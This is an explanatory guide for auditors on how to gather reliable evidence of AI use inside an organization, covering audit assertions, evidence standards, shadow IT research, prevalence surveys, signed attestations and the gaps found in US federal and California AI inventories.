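# How Auditors Can Gather Reliable Evidence of Actual AI Use Inside an Organization

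## What an auditor must establish and what counts as evidence

An audit of AI use examines what the people and software in an organization did with AI tools over some period, and whether this agrees with the organization's rules and with what it tells others. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against existing standards. Most of the AI audits they discuss examine the systems themselves, such as whether a model treats groups unequally or how carefully its developers documented it. An audit of use can leave those questions aside and examine who used which tool, with what data and with whose permission. This is harder to investigate at the companies that build the most capable models, because such a company owns the model, the logs and the network.

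Suppose an insurance broker with 400 employees has a written policy that allows one AI assistant, accessed only through company accounts, and forbids putting client data into any other. A dozen employees prefer other assistants and use them through personal accounts, some on their own phones. The finance team has also set up an agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software) to match invoices against payments. The agent logs in through a service account (a login that belongs to a program, not a person), and nobody has added the agent to the AI inventory, the firm's list of the AI systems it uses. When an auditor asks whether the firm follows its AI policy, the compliance manager sincerely answers yes.

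### From a vague question to testable assertions

The manager's answer is hard to test because the question doesn't specify whose conduct counts, over what months, or how many lapses would turn a yes into a no. Auditors break such a question into assertions, which are specific statements that evidence could show to be false. Each assertion needs a population (everything the statement covers), a period, and a unit in which to count. For the broker, a first set might look like this.

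| Assertion | Population | Period | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session in the approved assistant's log took place, under the user and date shown | All sessions in the log | January to June 2026 | Session |
| The AI inventory lists every agent that can reach the firm's systems | All agents with working logins, listed or not | 30 June 2026 | Agent |
| A named manager approved each service account before an agent used it | All service accounts that agents used | January to June 2026 | Account |
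| No claims handler put client data into an unapproved assistant | All claims handlers, on any device | January to June 2026 | Person |

Small changes in these columns can change the auditor's conclusion. If the last row covered only company laptops, the population would exclude staff who use their phones, and the assertion could be true while client data was still leaving the firm. If the finance team switched the agent on in April, an inventory check dated 31 March would find nothing wrong.

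The unit of measurement matters just as much. Suppose the 12 people with personal accounts each run 20 sessions a week, and the other 388 each run two on the approved assistant. Then 3 percent of the staff break the policy, but almost a quarter of all sessions do. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives either one without saying whether it counts people or sessions will mislead some readers.

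The assertions in the table test different properties of a record, and financial auditors have long had names for these properties. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts the claims that management makes in financial statements into five categories. Two apply to AI use almost unchanged. *Existence* means that the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means that the record leaves nothing out. The other three, valuation, ownership and presentation, fit AI use poorly, but the PCAOB lets auditors use different assertions if these are good enough to identify what could be wrong.

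For AI use, the two most useful additions are *accuracy*, meaning that each entry records the correct user, model, date and data, and *authorization*, meaning that someone with the power to permit the use did so beforehand. A record can have one property and lack another. The broker's log may be accurate to the second and still contain nothing from the personal accounts. The invoice agent may have made every match correctly and still be unauthorized if nobody approved it.

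### How much evidence, and how good

Besides AS 1105, the main source for what counts as evidence is International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues and national regulators adopt. The Irish regulator, IAASA, issued its version as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). Both texts are written for audits of financial statements, and neither binds someone who assesses AI use. They are still useful because both kinds of audit face the difficulty that the party under examination keeps the records, whether ledgers or usage logs.

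The latest amendments to AS 1105 apply to fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). ISA 500 is under revision. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. The revised standard would take effect about 18 months after approval, so the existing ISA 500 will probably govern audits into 2029.

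Both standards require evidence to be *sufficient* and *appropriate*. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a false assertion is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality. But more of the same kind of evidence, as the PCAOB puts it, "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". For example, 400 signed forms in which the broker's employees declare that they used only the approved assistant would be weak evidence, because those who broke the rule have the most reason to sign. One month of expense claims showing three subscriptions to other assistants would be more informative.

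Relevance depends partly on timing and detail. If the firm deletes its network records after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in July cannot use them to learn about January. IAASA notes that auditors may have to ask an organization to retain electronic data, or do the test while the data still exist. For AI use, auditors should make that request in the first week of the job. The approved vendor's monthly invoice lacks detail because it shows how many licenses the firm paid for but not who used them.

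### Why some evidence outranks other evidence

The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how the auditor obtained it. The two standards rank evidence by reliability, though IAASA presents the ranking as generalizations with important exceptions.

Evidence from an independent outside source usually ranks above evidence from inside the organization, because an outsider tends to have less stake in the answer and the organization cannot edit an outsider's files. The vendor's own record of sessions on the approved assistant therefore outranks a spreadsheet typed up by the compliance team. This ranking has important exceptions because, in the PCAOB's wording, the source must be knowledgeable as well as independent. The vendor of an unapproved assistant generally cannot tell which personal accounts belong to the broker's staff. Even a truthful letter from this independent vendor,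 stating that it has no business account for the firm, is almost no evidence about personal accounts.

A good deal of outside evidence also reaches the auditor through the organization. For example, the compliance manager downloads a usage report from the vendor's administration page, saves it as a spreadsheet and sends it on. Under the recent amendments to AS 1105, the auditor must understand where such information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it, or test the company's controls over handling it. For a usage report, the auditor can often take a shortcut by watching the administrator download it or by getting read-only access and running the report directly.

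That shortcut works because evidence an auditor obtains directly ranks above secondhand evidence. If the manager says that the firm's network blocks unapproved assistants, the auditor can take a company laptop and try to open ten of them. Both standards note that observation covers only the moment when it happens and that people may behave differently when watched. For example, a claims handler may open the approved assistant because an auditor is sitting at the next desk. The laptop test is less likely to be affected by such changes in behavior, but it cannot show that the block was already in place in March.

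IAASA also ranks documents above oral statements. Both standards rank originals above copies, so a raw export of a log is better evidence than a screenshot of it.

Asking people, which auditors call inquiry, ranks low as evidence. Auditors need it to find out where to look, but the PCAOB states that inquiry of company personnel does not by itself provide sufficient evidence for a relevant assertion. IAASA adds that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but alone it ordinarily does not provide sufficient evidence that there is none. A claims handler's admission to pasting a client's file into a personal AI account is therefore solid evidence, but if forty handlers deny doing so, the auditor still needs another source. IAASA also treats management's refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence.

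### Testing the organization's own data

An auditor of AI use has to rely on data that the organization produced. Both standards require the auditor to evaluate such data before using them, including by obtaining evidence that they are accurate and complete. IAASA gives the example of an auditor who tests a list of payments for authorization. If the list is incomplete, the result is less reliable, however careful the test. Similarly, if the broker's auditor draws 50 sessions from the approved assistant's log and finds a valid company account behind every one, the result does not cover use through personal accounts, because the log does not include those sessions.

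An auditor can test the data by holding a few sessions on the assistant, noting the times, and later looking for them in the log. The auditor can also test the controls around the data, for instance by finding out who can delete entries and whether anyone switched logging off during the period. Both checks matter because Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective system logging among the main organizational obstacles to auditing AI.

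Auditors currently have to consider the relevance and reliability of information, but the proposed ISA 500 would require them to evaluate both, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and leaves auditors to judge which of these matter for a given test. A companion proposal, for ISA 330, would bar auditors from designing procedures that favour confirming evidence or exclude contradictory evidence. This matters for AI use because the easiest records to obtain are those of the approved tool, which are nearly always consistent with the policy.

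### Reasonable and limited assurance

This work cannot produce certainty, so professional auditors state how sure they are. For *reasonable assurance*, the level of an ordinary financial audit, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to what IAASA calls "an acceptably low level". The conclusion is worded positively, as an opinion that the statement is fairly presented. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, often mainly inquiry and analysis of figures, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively, saying that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest the statement is materially wrong.

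A conclusion in the negative form is easy to misread when it concerns AI use. Readers may take "Nothing came to our attention that suggests client data went into unapproved tools" to mean "client data did not go into unapproved tools". How well the first statement supports the second depends on where the practitioner looked.

### Proving use and proving non-use

A single record can prove that someone used an unapproved assistant, no matter how many clean records exist elsewhere, if it is genuine and shows what the auditor takes it to show. A connection from a laptop to an assistant's website, for example, does not establish that anyone pasted client data into it. To prove that nobody used such an assistant, the auditor has to search and find nothing. How strongly that result supports the conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find any use that occurred.

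A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that unapproved use took place, and let *d* be the probability that the search would detect it if it did. Assume that the search raises no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that use took place is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the auditor starts with no idea either way, *p* is 50 percent. If the search would catch 95 percent of cases, an empty result lowers the probability to about 5 percent. If it would catch 30 percent, the probability falls only to 41 percent. If the search could not have detected the use, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50 percent, however many records the auditor read. This is the case when an auditor searches the approved assistant's log for signs of other assistants.

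Financial auditors call this problem the direction of testing. IAASA illustrates it with accounts payable, the sums a company owes its suppliers. Testing the recorded debts is useful when an auditor suspects that the company has overstated them, but it does not reveal unrecorded debts. To find those, the auditor has to start outside the ledger, with later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. The same rule applies to AI use. An auditor can test existence and accuracy by starting from the record, but to test completeness, the auditor has to start from traces that the broker's log and inventory did not produce, such as expense claims or the full list of service accounts, and check whether each one leads to an entry.

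Auditors can raise *d* by asking third parties who would know. IAASA notes that auditors use written confirmations from third parties to obtain evidence that a condition is absent, for example that a sales contract has no side agreement. With the firm's consent, the broker's auditor could ask the vendors of the main assistants whether any account uses an email address on the firm's domain, though this would miss accounts that staff opened with private addresses. Auditors can also measure *d* by running some sessions with unapproved tools on company devices and checking whether the search detects them. This test probably overestimates *d*, because some employees try to hide their use and the auditor does not.

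For these reasons, a careful auditor often reports something narrower than "there was no unapproved use." For example, the report might say that a search of company laptops caught nine of ten test sessions and found no other case between January and June. Management may find this less satisfying, but it lets readers judge how reliable the search was.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

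Some organizations will answer the auditor's opening question with a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization (ISO/IEC, 2023). The European standards body CEN approved the standard's text without modification in March 2026. A certificate is evidence from an independent party, but the auditor still has to determine what it is evidence of.

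Certification applies to a management system, which ISO/IEC (2023) defines as the connected elements an organization uses to establish policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. The organization must have an AI policy, assess its AI risks, choose controls to treat them, and carry out monitoring and internal audits. According to DQS, a certification body, certifiers usually audit this system against the standard's requirements in two stages, then carry out periodic surveillance. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules for the certifiers, including requirements on the competence of audit staff, the time an audit must take and sampling across several sites.

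Certifiers may well look at records of how the management system runs, but what they certify is that the system conforms to the standard. A system can conform even if a dozen employees use AI through personal accounts. The standard's definitions allow for this in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The organization also determines the scope of its own management system, and it can leave out controls on the standard's reference list if it documents a justification. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organization" can be a single department of a larger one, and a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational, at which point there may be little AI use to examine.

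An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the documented scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organization included or left out and why. The internal audit reports are also worth requesting. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, treats a company's own assessments of its AI as material for outside evaluators to verify, and the auditor should treat these reports the same way. If the broker's certificate covers only the claims department, the invoice agent is outside its scope because it belongs to finance.

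## Where unapproved AI use occurs and why it goes unrecorded

After turning a policy into assertions, an auditor has to decide where to search first. Auditors do this through risk assessment, estimating for each part of the organization how likely unrecorded use is and how much harm it could do. Most of the research that helps estimate the likelihood is older than today's AI assistants and concerns *shadow IT*, meaning software, services or devices that employees use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval. *Shadow AI* is shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI model, an AI feature or an agent.

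### Covert tools and openly managed ones

*Shadow IT Evaluation Model* (Rentrop and Zimmermann, 2012) describes shadow IT as systems, processes and organizational units that business departments set up on their own, generally without the IT department knowing about, accepting or supporting them. In its worked example, an industrial company had an official web-based service for travel expenses, but staff in the central accounts department built an Excel spreadsheet to use instead. They openly distributed it across the company and posted each new version on the intranet, without ever putting it through the IT department.

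*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 papers, uses the term "shadow IT" more narrowly, for tools that a department buys, builds or runs covertly, without coordinating with IT. It uses "business-managed IT" for tools that a department buys, builds or runs openly, either in agreement with IT or with responsibilities split between the two. A business-managed AI tool should have an owner and an entry in the AI inventory, so an auditor can treat a missing entry as a fault in the inventory. A covert tool will probably have no entry anywhere.

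Klotz and colleagues also count a covert tool as business-managed once the IT department has identified it. Auditors should be careful with this convention. If the broker's IT manager discovers the invoice agent in June and lets the finance team keep it, the agent counts as business-managed from then on, but nobody had authorized what it did in April and May.

Covert use can also be a response to enforcement. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017), a conceptual overview with no sample of its own, notes that IT managers sometimes ignore unapproved tools that everyone can see, because forcing people back to the official one would do more harm than good. Where managers enforce the rules consistently, users may hide what they do to avoid punishment. The paper offers, as a hypothesis for others to test, that bans push use into secrecy. *Spotlight on shadow IT*, from the UK's National Cyber Security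 Centre (NCSC), similarly warns that if an organization punishes staff, their peers will be reluctant to disclose their own practices. A strict ban with no recorded violations is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and may be a reason to search harder.

### Why employees go around the IT department

In the papers that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, published between 2000 and 2018, two causes came up most often, each in 41 percent of papers: a poor fit between the IT department and the business departments, and shortcomings in the official systems. Employees' own motivation and the behavior of their peers appeared in 30 percent. Slow IT departments and technology that had become easy to obtain each appeared in 21 percent. These percentages count papers, about half of which drew on case interviews, so they show which causes researchers have discussed and are only a loose guide to how often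 each one operates.

Zimmermann and Rentrop (2014), in *On the Emergence of Shadow IT*, looked more closely at how people make the decision. They interviewed 17 practitioners, seven from business departments and ten from IT, at companies with between 1,350 and 275,000 employees, and collected 39 examples. In 34, the IT department's services did not match business needs, and in all 34 the people involved assumed that official channels would be cumbersome. A wish for control played a decisive part in 11 examples, and personal habit or attachment to a tool did in nine.

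Zimmermann and Rentrop explain the pattern with transaction cost theory, which economists developed to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others. An employee who needs a tool can get it alone or ask the IT department, which means explaining the need, negotiating, waiting, and perhaps repeating the process when something has to change. If asking looks like more effort than acting alone, the result is shadow IT. The theory also explains why shadow IT had limits. In all three companies they studied in depth, departments turned to the IT department when a solution looked too difficult to build themselves, and in two of them some needs went unmet.

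AI probably weakens that limit. Opening an account with an assistant takes a few minutes, and an employee with a coding agent can build software that would once have needed a developer, but getting approval has not necessarily become faster. NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* lists slow request and approval processes among the reasons people find their own solutions. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that workers are turning to outside AI tools while employers' training and oversight lag behind. The broker's auditor can check for slow approvals by asking for every AI tool request, with the dates of the request and the decision, because a team that has waited four months for an answer may already be using the tool without approval.

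A good approved assistant does not necessarily prevent unapproved AI use. Klotz and colleagues cite an experiment in which users and non-users of shadow systems rated the mandatory system equally useful. Haag and Eckhardt describe employees who use WhatsApp for team messages because their colleagues press them to, although nothing is wrong with the official tool. If AI use spreads in the same way, it will cluster in teams, so auditors who confirm one user have reason to examine that person's colleagues.

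Research gives auditors little reason to focus on careless or disgruntled staff. In the studies that Klotz and colleagues summarize, shadow IT users were more motivated and goal-oriented than their co-workers. One study found that 80 percent of people who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. In another, four of nine organizations had no IT policy that would cover shadow IT. Managers may not see a problem either. In interviews with ten IT managers and ten business managers, all the IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the business managers were concerned about them. Much unapproved AI use may therefore go unrecorded because neither the employee nor the supervisor thinks there is anything to report.

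### How researchers found shadow IT

In *Shadow IT*, Silic and Back (2014) analyzed a database of the software in use at an organization. *Shadow IT A view from behind the curtain* (2015), a blogger's reading notes on the paper, describes the organization as a Fortune 500 firm with over 10,000 employees, where a scan of each computer retrieved a list of all the installed software. The most common shadow systems were content apps, utility tools and "greynet" programs, which users install and which evade network controls. The great advantage of this method is that nobody has to admit to using unapproved software. But the study covers only one firm, and the scan finds only installed software.

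Zimmermann and Rentrop combined several sources in the three companies they studied. *Managing Shadow IT Instances* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2014) sets out the steps. The researchers began with documents and technical records, checked the results with IT staff, and then interviewed people in the business departments for one to two hours each. They asked about every tool, official or not, that supported a particular work process, and mapped those tools onto the process. They classified any tool missing from the official architecture as shadow IT.

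| Company | Work examined | Sources besides interviews | Shadow IT found | Share of all IT solutions in that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, 1,300 employees | Benefits statements | Manuals, process models, architecture documents, service catalogs | 6 | 15% |
| Engineering firm, 47,500 employees | Order management in one manufacturing unit | Manuals, process models, help-desk reports or earlier queries about shadow IT | 52 | 57% |
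| Electronics maker, 5,500 employees | Corporate marketing | Architecture documents, service catalogs, software inventory, help-desk reports or earlier queries | 41 | 66% |

Zimmermann and Rentrop link the insurer's low share to the good fit between its IT and business departments. That may be right, but they also searched the insurer least thoroughly. They used no software inventory or help-desk reports there, and interviewed two people from the business side, compared with five at the engineering firm and three at the electronics maker. They acknowledge that they may have missed some instances. Similarly, when an auditor compares departments, one may have the fewest findings because it has the fewest records.

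The researchers told business staff that they were studying the company's IT architecture, because people who had circumvented policies would be unlikely to admit it. What staff described rarely matched the company's documents, but it was closer to the results of software scans and to help-desk tickets about unknown programs. An auditor usually has to disclose the purpose of the audit, but can still start with a process, such as settling a claim, and ask which tools people use at each step. This produces a list of tools that doesn't depend on the inventory, so the auditor can use it to test whether the inventory is complete.

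### What changes when the tool is AI

The causes of shadow IT probably apply to AI almost unchanged, because they have more to do with people and approval processes than with technology, but the methods for detecting shadow IT apply less well.

An employee can use an AI assistant in a browser without installing anything. A scan like the one Silic and Back relied on would list the browser but not the assistant, although network and account records may still show it. Help-desk tickets may also become less informative, because employees who have trouble with an assistant can ask it for help.

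Vendors also add AI to software that the organization has already approved. Suppose the IT department approved the broker's claims software in 2023, and in 2026 the vendor adds a button that summarizes a client's file with an AI model. A claims handler who presses it hasn't brought in a new tool or bypassed anyone. Haag and Eckhardt's concept of shadow IT includes approved software that employees change in unapproved ways, but here the vendor made the change. The inventory may correctly list the program but omit the AI use. The auditor has to find out whether anyone approved the feature, and whether the vendor sends the file to another company to produce the summary.

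Personal accounts were a problem before AI, and NCSC's *Shadow IT* already counts work data in an employee's personal cloud storage as shadow IT. An employee's personal AI account may be free or paid. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on workers who buy AI tools with their own money, and these subscriptions won't appear in expense claims. If the employee also uses a private phone on a mobile connection, the firm may have no record of the session.

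Agents can also be harder to discover through interviews than earlier shadow IT. Zimmermann and Rentrop could learn about a spreadsheet by interviewing the people who used it, but an agent may run with nobody at the keyboard, and the person who set it up may have changed jobs. Klotz and colleagues describe a similar weakness in older shadow systems, which often depended on one or a few employees and had little documentation. The work done in a spreadsheet usually stops when its owner leaves, whereas an agent can continue as long as its login remains valid. Every employee at the broker could therefore answer "which AI tools do you use?" honestly and completely without revealing the invoice agent.

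### What the prevalence surveys count

Recent surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common, but their figures are hard to compare. In June, *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* (Hale, 2026) reported that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools. Three days later, *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

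The June and October figures describe different things, so they do not show a fall between those months. A tool can be unapproved without being banned, because nobody has considered it. "Every month" excludes people who tried an assistant once. "Unapproved tools" might include ordinary software as well as AI. The two June figures may come from the same survey, in which case one does not confirm the other.

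The sponsor also matters, because a company that sells a remedy has a reason to publicize a large problem. TechRadar, the technology news site that published all three articles, tagged Udinmwen's with the name of PagerDuty, which sells IT incident management software, and Hale's October article with that of Ricoh, which sells office equipment and services. A sponsor's numbers may still be accurate, but an auditor should read the questionnaire before relying on them.

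Surveys about secrecy measure hidden use, which is not always unapproved. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employers. If 60 percent of workers used AI, that would be about a fifth of all workers. Woollacott reports that the consulting firm Deloitte found that many workers keep quiet because they worry managers will think AI can do their jobs. Workers with that worry have a reason to hide their use of even an approved assistant.

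The older figures for shadow IT vary for similar reasons. Haag and Eckhardt repeat a trade article's claim that 80 percent of end users and 90 percent of functional managers use it. Zimmermann and Rentrop cite practitioner studies in which two-thirds of IT managers acknowledged shadow IT in their organizations. Their own results, from 15 to 66 percent, are shares of IT solutions. Figures this far apart could all describe one company. At the broker, 3 percent of the staff use unapproved assistants. If they use three different ones, three of the four assistants in use at the firm, or 75 percent, are unapproved. The compliance manager, if surveyed, would say the firm had no shadow AI.

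An academic or official survey from the client's own country and industry, with published questions, would be a better guide than any of the 2026 headlines. It would still rest on self-reports, which contain errors, and would describe an average workplace, so it could not establish what happened at the broker.

For some purposes, however, an auditor does not need an accurate rate. Suppose that only 1 percent of employees at firms like the broker used unapproved AI, a fiftieth of the rate in the October headline, and that each person decided independently. The chance that none of the 400 employees used it would be 0.99^400, or about 2 percent. In the formula for a search that finds nothing, the starting probability *p* would then be 98 percent instead of 50. If a search with a 95 percent chance of detecting use found nothing, the probability would still be about 73 percent. Colleagues influence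 one another, so use is probably more clustered than this calculation assumes, and the chance that a firm has no users is somewhat higher than 2 percent. The rate matters more for small groups. In a claims team of 40, the same 1 percent gives a 33 percent chance of at least one user, and an auditor would need better evidence before assuming there was one.

### Where to look first

Likelihood alone should not set the order of the search. Rentrop and Zimmermann rate each shadow system from 0 to 10 on several kinds of importance, including its effect on business processes, security and compliance, and then weight the ratings for the company concerned. The travel-expense spreadsheet scored 9 for compliance, although it was only a spreadsheet. An auditor can weigh places in the same spirit before knowing which tools are there. For a firm like the broker, a reasonable order would be:

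1. **Personal accounts in teams that handle client data.** They are quick to open, may leave no trace in the firm's purchasing records, and a single pasted file can break the policy.
2. **Service accounts and other logins that programs use.** An agent can repeat an unauthorized action thousands of times, and staff may not know it exists. If agents can make payments or change client records, this belongs at the top.
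3. **AI features in approved software.** A vendor's update can reach everyone who has the program, and the original approval may be older than the feature.
4. **Teams with refused or long-delayed requests for AI tools.** They have shown that they want a tool, and the official route has not given them one.
5. **Departments with their own budget or technical staff.** They can buy or build tools without help from IT. They come last because they often do so openly, and an auditor who asks how the work gets done has a good chance of hearing about it.

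## Attestations and AI inventories supplied by management

Early in an audit, management can usually supply an AI inventory and an *attestation*, a signed statement such as a letter in which the broker's compliance manager declares that no client data went into unapproved assistants. Both documents come from the organization being audited, and both can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. Government auditors, journalists and researchers have compared official AI inventories and notices with other evidence, and the gaps they found suggest what an auditor should ask for.

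### What a signature adds

A signature ties a claim to a named person, whom the auditor can ask how they know. Depending on the contract and the country, someone who knowingly signs a false statement may face dismissal, a claim for damages or prosecution, and even an honest signer has a reason to check first. If the compliance manager calls the head of finance before signing and learns about the invoice agent, the attestation has been useful before the auditor reads it. Signing also fixes the wording. A manager who says in a meeting that "everyone uses the approved tool" can later explain that this meant company laptops only, which is harder to do after signing a statement about all devices.

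A signature cannot add knowledge that the signer lacks, and the broker's compliance manager does not know about the dozen colleagues with personal accounts.

The formula for a search that finds nothing also applies to a signed denial, if *d* is the chance that the signer would have learned of unapproved use and disclosed it. Suppose the auditor starts with a 98 percent probability that someone uses unapproved AI, the figure for a firm of 400 where each employee has a 1 percent chance of doing so. If the manager would hear of such use one time in ten, a signed denial lowers the probability only to 97.8 percent. If the manager first ran a search that would catch nine cases in ten, the same denial lowers it to 83 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the search, so an attestation, like an oral answer, cannot support a conclusion alone.

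People who sign attestations tend to know less about actual AI use the further they are from the work. California's technology department compiles a statewide inventory from what agencies report. Its chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters (2025) that even where an agency has a contract for a system, "we don't know how or if they're using it". A company can reduce this problem by having each department head sign for their own department before the compliance manager signs for the whole firm.

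### Drafting a statement that evidence can contradict

A weak attestation might read: "To the best of my knowledge, the company uses AI responsibly and in line with its policy, and I am not aware of any material breach." This would be very hard to prove false because it specifies no period, and "responsibly" and "material" have no agreed threshold. "To the best of my knowledge" also limits the claim to what the manager knows. An auditor who found a dozen personal accounts would still have to prove that the manager knew about them, which protects managers who sign without checking.

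A better statement about the broker's claims handlers might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, none of the company's 40 claims handlers used a company laptop to put client data into an AI assistant other than the approved one, apart from the exception below. I make no claim about private phones or home computers.
>
> On 6 July, the IT manager searched the network records of all 40 laptops for connections to the 60 assistants listed in the annex, and found none. The company deletes these records after 30 days, so the search went back only to 6 June. The finance team searched the handlers' expense claims for all six months and found no AI subscriptions.
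>
> On 12 May, one handler pasted a client's file into a personal account and told me the next day. I know of no other case.
>
> Signed by the compliance manager, 10 July 2026

One genuine record of a second case would contradict this statement, whether or not the manager knew about the case. Readers can also see from the description of the search that the claim has little support, since the network records covered only 25 of the 181 days. The auditor can repeat the search or check it with trial sessions.

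The auditor's assertion covers claims handlers' AI use on any device, but the manager's attestation excludes private phones, so it supports only part of the assertion. This limited attestation is still better than one that covers phones nobody examined. The auditor can look for other evidence about the phones or report that part as untested.

An auditor who has already found an expense claim for an unapproved AI assistant may want to request the manager's attestation before mentioning the claim. A manager who lists the assistant has probably made real inquiries, while an omission is some evidence, though only from one case, that the manager's inquiries were limited.

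An attestation that an AI inventory is complete also needs to state how the organization defined AI, the date on which the list was correct, and which tools it considered but left out, and why. Many gaps in official inventories arose from the definition, the date, or the exclusions.

### US federal inventories

A 2020 executive order and then a 2022 law have required US federal agencies to publish annual inventories of their AI "use cases". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories for fiscal year 2022 and reported in December 2023 that five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use they listed, while 15 had gaps or errors. The stage of development was unknown for 346 of the 1,241 listed uses, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The agencies' explanations included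 staff errors and different readings of the instructions, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*.

Reading an inventory can show an auditor which fields are blank, but not which systems were left out. Three agencies, including the Small Business Administration (SBA), told GAO that they had no AI uses and therefore submitted no inventory. GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its May report on AI in small business programs, that the SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. Yet the SBA had used machine learning against fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, and FedScoop reports that an internal inventory from 2024 listed 21 uses.

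ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had nothing to report. By 2026, the agency could not determine why it had not published inventories, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. An auditor who receives an empty inventory should therefore ask who decided there was nothing to list, when they decided it, and which tools they considered.

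GAO tested completeness more directly at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For its March report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO searched documents for uses that might be missing from the inventory, then interviewed the officials responsible for those uses. It found several AI-enabled tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. None appeared in the inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025.

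The dates in the inventory also suggest that the first list was incomplete. The IRS published that list in August 2022 with 10 uses, but GAO identified 43 others that had begun before then and did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. On those figures, the first list contained about a fifth of the uses already under way. That estimate is rough because the IRS later split some entries into several and the rules on what to list changed. For example, government guidance required agencies to list all regression models (statistical formulas that predict one quantity from others) in 2023 but not in 2024, so the same software could enter and leave the inventory while doing the same job.

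Changing rules were not the only cause of delay, as officials also said that it took time to communicate the requirements within the agency. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. If the broker's inventory records when each use began and when someone listed it, an auditor can calculate the usual delay. If that delay is six months, the inventory probably omits much of what started in the past six months.

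Start dates also help an auditor tell whether an inventory grew because the organization adopted more AI or because it discovered uses it already had. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that 11 agencies listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, while their listed generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Much of this growth is probably new use, since most of the IRS's listed uses began after mid-2022.

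An organization may also keep more than one inventory. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 AI uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one. The rules let agencies withhold sensitive uses, some research projects and some common commercial products. If the broker copied the exemption for commercial products, its inventory could omit the AI features its staff use most. An auditor should ask for the fullest version and the rules for what any shorter version leaves out.

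### How California's count went from zero to six

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about employment, education or criminal justice. The California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies to compile the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

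CalMatters, a news organization, compared this result with what it already knew. The state's corrections department was giving most prisoners recidivism scores, which estimate how likely they are to commit another crime, using tools that included a program called COMPAS. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the 2020 holidays it paused benefits for 1.1 million people, about 600,000 of whom had legitimate claims. The evidence about corrections was stronger because its scoring was still going on. The events of 2020 could not show what the employment department was using in 2024, and the department refused to tell CalMatters, arguing that the information could help criminals.

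The California Department of Technology left each agency to interpret the law. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the department tells agencies that need help with the definition to contact their own lawyers, and it gives a system that recommends approving or denying benefits as an example of high risk. A 97 percent response rate does not show whether agencies applied the definition correctly, or whether anyone compared the definition with a list of the software they used.

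The department questioned agencies more closely the following year. For the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), it surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported a high-risk system. (The number of agencies fell mainly because the department now counted the California State University as one agency rather than counting each campus.) It asked, among other things, whether the automated features were in use and whether they materially affected people. The final inventory contained six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial.

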